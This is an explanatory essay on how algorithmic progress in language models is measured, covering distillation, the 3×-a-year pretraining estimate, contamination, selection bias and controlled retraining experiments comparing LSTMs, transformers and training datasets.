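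Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled when measuring catch-up progress. Developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, whether by copying their probabilities, generating data with them or having them help with the research. He thinks a measure of how quickly others catch up should include those advantages. He adds that this applies only if the developer has access to the teacher, citing a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

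There is good reason to treat distillation differently from other ways of reducing training compute when measuring frontier progress. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. An ordinary tenfold improvement in method would let a developer use another 10^25 FLOP to get what would previously have taken 10^26. Distillation might let a student trained with 10^24 FLOP match the existing model, but training the student with 10^25 FLOP would not match a 10^26 model, because no teacher that good exists. Ho writes in Epoch AI's essay that distillation moves the curve to the left without giving access to higher capabilities at the same compute.

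This argument holds for distillation by itself, but a student can surpass its teacher with further training. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5. On the Rosetta Stone capability scale, o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. If Ho's guess is right, distillation gave o3 a starting point that took less compute to reach, and reasoning training then took it past the old frontier. Excluding every distilled model could therefore remove some real frontier progress from the data.

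Scher's objection is therefore correct for the quantity he wants to measure, and excluding distilled models makes more sense for the frontier. The estimated rate is still about 5× a year with distilled models included, so the exclusion made little difference. Including them also let Ho and colleagues use Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family to estimate k, and the average fell only from 0.168 to 0.1625.

This test is weak on its own because the main estimate follows the most capable models at each date, and most distilled models are smaller, less capable versions of those. A better test is the researchers' other estimate, which follows the models with the highest algorithmic quality, where efficient distilled models should be more common. Including distilled models changed those rates for the three LLaMA families from 8×, 4× and 30× a year to 9×, 4× and 30×.

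But both tests depend on knowing which models are distilled, and developers often don't say. A model with an undisclosed teacher would be in the data both times, so the comparison could not detect its effect. Synthetic data is even harder to exclude. Ho and colleagues think that many recent models used it, but don't know how much, or how much should disqualify a model. The similar results show that the known distilled models have little effect on the estimate, but not how fast progress would be without distillation.

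### How common distillation is

Developers openly distil their own models. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller Llama 4 models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says frontier developers routinely distil their models into smaller, cheaper versions. According to *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026), Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told a federal court in 2026 that distillation was "standard practice".

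Distillation from a competitor's model is harder to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can see its own traffic, but it competes with these companies and hasn't shown how much the exchanges improved their models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million of the exchanges. If those averaged 10,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would total at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

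Other evidence suggests that the practice is widespread. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, with companies building software to automate it. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department. The records do not show how much compute distillation saves the many organisations that use it.

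Distillation can also run from a Chinese teacher to an American student. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Developers also differ in whether they distil rivals' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the practice in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026). If so, two models with the same recorded compute can differ in how much they learned from a teacher, even when they come from the same country and year.

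Some researchers try to identify a model's teacher by looking for words and phrases that the model uses unusually often. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this kind of evidence. Models can have similar styles for other reasons, such as training on the same web pages, which now contain a lot of AI-written text.

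American developers are trying to restrict distillation. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced new protections in October 2026, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. Such measures can't stop all distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with the models through legitimate accounts. A developer can also keep its best model private or offer it only to selected customers.

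The catch-up rates were measured for 2023 to 2025, when developers could buy access to most leading models. If restrictions work, a developer that is behind will have to learn from weaker teachers or pay to train its own. The tenfold saving in the example would shrink towards zero, and catch-up progress would slow even if training methods kept improving at the same pace.

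## Estimates made from pretraining alone

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, comes from testing how well language models predict ordinary text after pretraining. This test has no questions to answer, so reasoning at length and practising a test format don't affect the results, but copies of the test text in the training data still could. The estimate also misses most of the improvements developers have made since late 2024, and its statistical method has problems that controlled experiments only partly solve.

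### How the 3× estimate works

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They recorded each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and loss on WikiText-2, WikiText-103 or Penn Treebank, which are public text collections. The two WikiText collections consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text. Researchers have tested language models on these texts for many years, so models from both ends of the period have results on the same scale.

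The researchers started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and of its training data. They then let both inputs become more effective with time:

L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data and t is time in years. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls as the model and its data grow. N × e^(gt) is the effective number of parameters, which is the number a model would have needed to do equally well using the starting year's methods. D × e^(ht) is the effective amount of data.

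Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. The fitted coefficients give about 0.06 for g and 0.90 for h, so the yearly factor is e^0.96, or about 2.6. When the researchers repeated the fit on resampled data, the median estimate was that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which Epoch AI rounds to 3.

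Taken at face value, these numbers mean that models became about 2.5 times more efficient each year at using data and only 6 per cent more efficient at using parameters. The total gain is much more certain than this split, because an error that raises one rate tends to lower the other. Anson Ho has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the split. The equation also can't separate better data from better use of the same data.

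The original 95 per cent interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months per halving, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. With updated data it runs from 1.5× to 64×, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, although the central estimate is still 3×. Parker Whitfill found an error in the code that made little difference to the numbers. The updated interval includes Aaron Scher's weighted mean of 57×, so the two studies don't formally contradict each other.

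The interval is wide partly because the fit can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation and checked how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

As a rougher check, they tracked the compute needed to match the loss of three models. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM (1.7× a year), 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1×) and 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3×). These rates vary far less than Scher's, which ranged from 2× to 30,000×, but they still depend on which model's loss is used as the threshold.

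Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 implies a saving of about 22,000-fold. The data don't show a saving of even 10,000-fold, and the researchers point out that nobody trained early designs with enough compute for such a comparison. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so by this estimate algorithms contributed less to progress than compute did.

### Copies of the test text

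A model's loss depends on the probability it gives to each next token. The model can't write out its reasoning first, so longer answers can't improve the result. It also doesn't choose between lettered options, which rules out the advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models on multiple-choice tests.

Benchmark tuning could still affect these estimates. Researchers competed for low perplexity on WikiText and Penn Treebank, and may have gradually adopted more favourable ways of measuring it, such as letting a model adapt to the test text during evaluation. Ho and colleagues excluded non-standard evaluations where they could identify them. They argue that the remaining differences are too small to matter much compared with a year of algorithmic progress, which lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent.

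Contamination could produce a change of that size. A model with a perplexity of 20 has a loss of 3.0, and a 10 per cent fall in perplexity lowers the loss by 0.105. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model had memorised 3.5 per cent of the test text and predicted the rest no better than before. Wikipedia is public and a common source of training text, so the large web collections used to train newer models may well include the test articles.

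Perfect recall of an article is unlikely after seeing it only a few times, so the number of copies probably overstates the effect. A bias in the opposite direction would make progress look slower than it was. WikiText comes with its own training articles, and early language models commonly trained on them. Those models were trained on exactly the kind of text in the test, whereas a later model trained on the general web saw mostly other kinds of text. Either bias changes the measured rate only if it differs between older and newer models. To test for memorization, researchers could compare each model's loss on WikiText with its loss on articles written after its training ended.

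The choice of training data affects loss even if the data contains no test articles. Filtering web pages for well-written explanations will probably make a model better at predicting encyclopedia articles, but perhaps worse at predicting forum posts. Training on text written by other models could have a similar effect. The rate of progress measured on Wikipedia would then not hold for text in general.

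Newer models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token. Ho and colleagues estimate that the resulting yearly drop in loss is 10 to 60 per cent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. This improvement is real, but its size depends on how much text each researcher let the model see during the test.

### What text prediction leaves out

Ho and colleagues set out to measure pretraining, so they excluded fine-tuning, prompting methods and search. This left out little compute for most of the period they studied, but it did leave out some large gains. Ho's list for Epoch AI includes a 2023 study in which individual post-training methods usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would have.

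For recent models the omission is much more serious. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Not everyone agrees about which base model OpenAI used for o3. But if the newsletter is right, a measure based only on pretraining would have shown no progress at OpenAI during those 18 months.

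The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning determines how much a pretraining rate can tell us about the total. Suppose pretraining becomes three times more efficient in a year and reinforcement learning doesn't improve at all. If P is the original pretraining compute and R is the compute for reinforcement learning, the total compute needed for the same model falls by a factor of

(P + R) / (P/3 + R).

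When R is 1 per cent of P, the saving is 2.9-fold, almost the full pretraining rate. It falls to 1.5-fold when R equals P and to 1.2-fold when R is three times P. Reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient too, which would make the true saving larger, but nobody can work out by how much from text loss.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training, with no explanation. If that figure is right, multiplying it by the 3× a year from pretraining gives a total of 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess of 10×. But Ho doesn't put much weight on Anthropic's figure, so the agreement may mean very little.

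A loss-based estimate also misses most gains from distillation, because developers often distil a model by fine-tuning it on a teacher's answers after pretraining. If a developer puts a teacher's text into the pretraining data instead, the gain can show up in the loss, but the estimate still leaves out the teacher's compute. This can't have mattered much for most models from 2012 to 2023, but it would matter in a similar study of models from 2025 or 2026.

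Loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens in a text have little to do with whether its argument is correct. A long proof can fail because of one wrong symbol, which adds almost nothing to the average. Pretraining improves models at mathematics and coding as well as at prediction, but the same fall in loss can correspond to a large or a small gain in a particular skill. In one case from an experiment described below, the design with the lower loss had worse benchmark scores than the alternative.

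### When budgets depend on methods

The equation used by Ho and colleagues ignores differences between developers. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimated rate of algorithmic progress when developers choose their budgets partly based on how good their methods are.

His argument is easiest to follow if we consider only the training data. Let ε be how much more efficient a developer is than the average for its time. Then

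log L = log B − β log D − βht − βε.

A researcher can observe D and t but not ε. Suppose developers with better methods also train on more data, perhaps because the richest companies have the best engineers. The fit will then attribute the effect of their better methods to the amount of data, so it will overestimate β and underestimate h, the yearly rate.

If developers with worse methods use more data to compensate, the bias reverses, and the fit underestimates the benefit of more data and overestimates the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. A company whose efficient model already leads the field has less reason to pay for a bigger training run. Rohin Shah made a similar point about Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3.

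Developers can differ widely in how much compute they need to reach the same benchmark score. A reader commenting on a 2026 post about algorithmic progress compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023. Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores with roughly a tenth of the compute. Better data, including far more books, may explain the difference.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and invented differences in efficiency. He set the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The method estimated 16.5 per cent a year when efficiency and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. With stronger correlations, the error reached a factor of about four. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ, and he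 warns against taking them too seriously.

He also compared the fitted value of β, about 0.04, with values of around 0.37 from experiments in which the methods stayed the same. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly rate is the coefficient on time divided by β, so using the experimental value would make the rate about nine times smaller. Progress in the use of data would fall from about 2.5× a year to about 1.1×, which is hardly any.

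Whitfill presents this as a first attempt, and there are good reasons to doubt a correction that large. The experimental exponent applies only to loss above the irreducible loss, a floor that even a perfect model can't get below because text is never fully predictable. Ho and colleagues fitted their main equation without a floor, which tends to make the exponent smaller. They say that adding a floor barely changed their exponents, but that their data are too poor to estimate the floor well. They attribute the difference from the experimental exponent mainly to the range of compute in their data, because scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar improvements over that range.

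Whitfill's general argument is stronger than his factor of nine. It applies to almost any estimate made from existing models, including those based on benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone method avoids part of the problem by using a separate quality term for each model.

### Retraining old designs

Researchers can remove this bias by training old and new designs themselves and deciding how much compute each one gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his team trained LSTMs and transformers on the same filtered web text, using the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and tested them on the same held-out sample. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips.

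This setup removes several other doubts too. Neither design can gain from having seen more copies of the test text, neither has a teacher, and the team measured the number of operations instead of relying on developers' announcements. The team fitted a curve to the best results for each design, using an irreducible loss of 1.9:

modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × F^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × F^(−0.067)

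where F is training compute. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with F:

LSTM compute / F = constant × F^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = constant × F^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Epoch AI reports that the saving in the first version of the paper was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The revised version gives 7.9-fold at about 10^15 FLOP.

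Most other changes the team tested brought small savings that did not grow with scale. Replacing an older activation function (part of the calculation inside each layer) gave a 1.17-fold saving, and newer schedules for the learning rate saved less than 5 per cent. Such savings also overlap, so multiplying those from separate papers can greatly overstate the total. When the team reversed four improvements in a modern transformer one at a time, the results suggested a combined 3.4-fold loss of efficiency, but reversing all four at once reduced efficiency only 1.3-fold.

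The other large, growing gain came from a better balance between model size and data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at that of Google's much larger PaLM.

To estimate progress at the frontier, Gundlach's team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which their trend line gives as a typical leading budget for 2023. The gains of 352-fold from transformers, 3.7-fold from better balance and 2.6-fold from everything else multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The paper's first version gave 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP. Both rates are below 3× a year but well within the wide interval around that figure.

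The LSTMs were all trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, so reaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extrapolating by more than five orders of magnitude. The comparison requires extrapolating even further, because by the fitted curves an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, to match a well-balanced transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Small errors in the exponents grow over such a long extrapolation. When the researchers changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years that is 1.8× to 2.6× a year, so the yearly rate is much less sensitive than the total. This range leaves out other sources of error. The curves might bend at untested scales, and LSTMs have had far less tuning at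 large scale than transformers. On the other hand, the tests used passages of only 128 tokens, and a transformer's advantage probably grows with longer ones.

Ho and colleagues had estimated a compute-equivalent gain from transformers of only 6.6-fold for a budget of 10^22 FLOP, with an interval from 3.2 to 28. In their equation, transformers could lower the loss by a fixed percentage but had the same exponents as older designs, so the equation could not represent a gain like the one in the experiments. They also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. This suggests that existing results can't settle whether gains grow with scale.

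If they do, the measured rate of progress depends on what we compare new models with. For example, if a series of transformers uses the same unchanged recipe, including mixture of experts, and grows with the leading compute budgets, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

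A rate measured this way would fall if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept working at the same pace. It would also overstate progress for a developer with a small compute budget, because the gains from the transformer and from better balancing model size and training data are much smaller at low compute.

### Retraining on old data

Gundlach's team kept the training text the same, so their experiments can't measure the contribution of better data. For that they used a figure from other studies, about 3-fold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the model recipe and the training text. They took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked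 from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web.

At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Switching both from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57× a year. Multiplying the separate reductions would give a factor of 44, about three times as much, so here too the gains overlap.

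Patel and Han used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed text would favour whichever training data most resembled that text. However, UltraFineWeb's creators chose its text partly by training a classifier to predict which data would improve a model's performance, and such a filter can select text that helps with common tests. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from training data that suits this kind of benchmark.

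Two of their results show how much the choice of test matters. At 10^19 FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored worse on the benchmarks than the older GPT-2 recipe but had a lower loss on held-out educational text. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks contain mostly everyday English, so much of what a model learns from the Pile would not help.

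These experiments also used small models. Patel and Han think careful filtering might matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from weaker text too. Their data gains come mostly from better selection of existing web pages, and they did not test synthetic text or text written by paid experts. Their rate of 1.57× a year therefore applies to small models with public recipes, and progress at the frontier could well be faster.

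### Several kinds of progress under one name

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that people use "algorithmic progress" for several things that shouldn't be combined into one yearly rate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he is not an expert on language model training and wrote the post quickly. The table lists his five categories, and its last column applies them to a rate based on text loss and training compute.

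| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate | Effect on a loss-based rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformers, optimisers, mixture of experts | Transformers, plus less than 10× since 2018 | Counts in full |
| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but no figure | Counts if the test passages are long |
| Engineering for particular hardware | Faster code, lower numerical precision | Perhaps 3× to 20× on a fixed setup, with a ceiling | Mostly none, because it saves time and money, not operations |
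| Better data | Filtering, expert-written text, distillation | Important, but no figure | Depends on the test text |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images | Not really a gain in efficiency | None |

A gain of 10× since 2018 is only about 30 per cent a year. Byrnes thinks the 3× estimate is higher mainly because the advantage of transformers grows with scale. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and never improved them, but used so much more compute by 2025 that the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold. Byrnes says the method of Ho and colleagues would count that growth as algorithmic progress.

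One commenter doubted that the method would do this, because the data after 2018 include transformers of many sizes and dates. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress among them. The objection is correct in principle, but in practice larger models also tend to be newer, and more than half the models in the data are not transformers. When Ho and colleagues used only the non-transformers, the interval for the halving time was so wide that it included zero. Ho has since accepted that growing gains probably explain part of his result, but noted that the experiments behind this idea are small.

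Other commenters objected to the categories. One argued that learning from human feedback and reasoning training do improve efficiency, because a small model with them can match a larger model without them. The commenter is right by the usual definition of a compute-equivalent gain, and Anson Ho and Arden Berg found a tenfold gain of this kind for early reasoning models. But a loss-based rate doesn't include that gain, and Byrnes's argument depends on that omission.

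The same commenter argued that data and algorithms can't be cleanly separated. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are useless without a training method that can learn from them, and a better algorithm may have produced a synthetic text. Beren Millidge's view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* also depends on this distinction. It is clear enough for text filtering, but there may be no correct way to divide the credit between data and algorithms in reinforcement learning.

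Another commenter listed many methods that Gundlach's team had not tested, including several from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and put the saving from one new optimiser at about twofold. A co-author replied that the paper covers only the period to 2023, like the estimate it tries to explain. That answers the criticism, but it also means the paper's results don't show that progress since 2023 has been slow. Byrnes raised his estimate for the core algorithm to 10× after reading such comments.

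Byrnes also doubts the guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because he suspects that it counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, which then have to exchange more data, so the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. Someone could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the growth in the company's compute already includes it. Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what Amodei meant.

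To check his own account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training cost fell 600-fold in seven years, from roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 to about $73 for nanochat. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core algorithm, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Only the algorithm and data reduce the number of training operations, by a combined 40×, or 1.7× a year.

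That is close to the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured, but Byrnes chose his factors to show that his account was plausible, so they are weak evidence. Ho and colleagues' fit at GPT-2's level of loss gives 4.1× a year between 2019 and 2023. The two studies used different tests, years and models, and any of these differences could explain why this rate is more than twice Patel and Han's.
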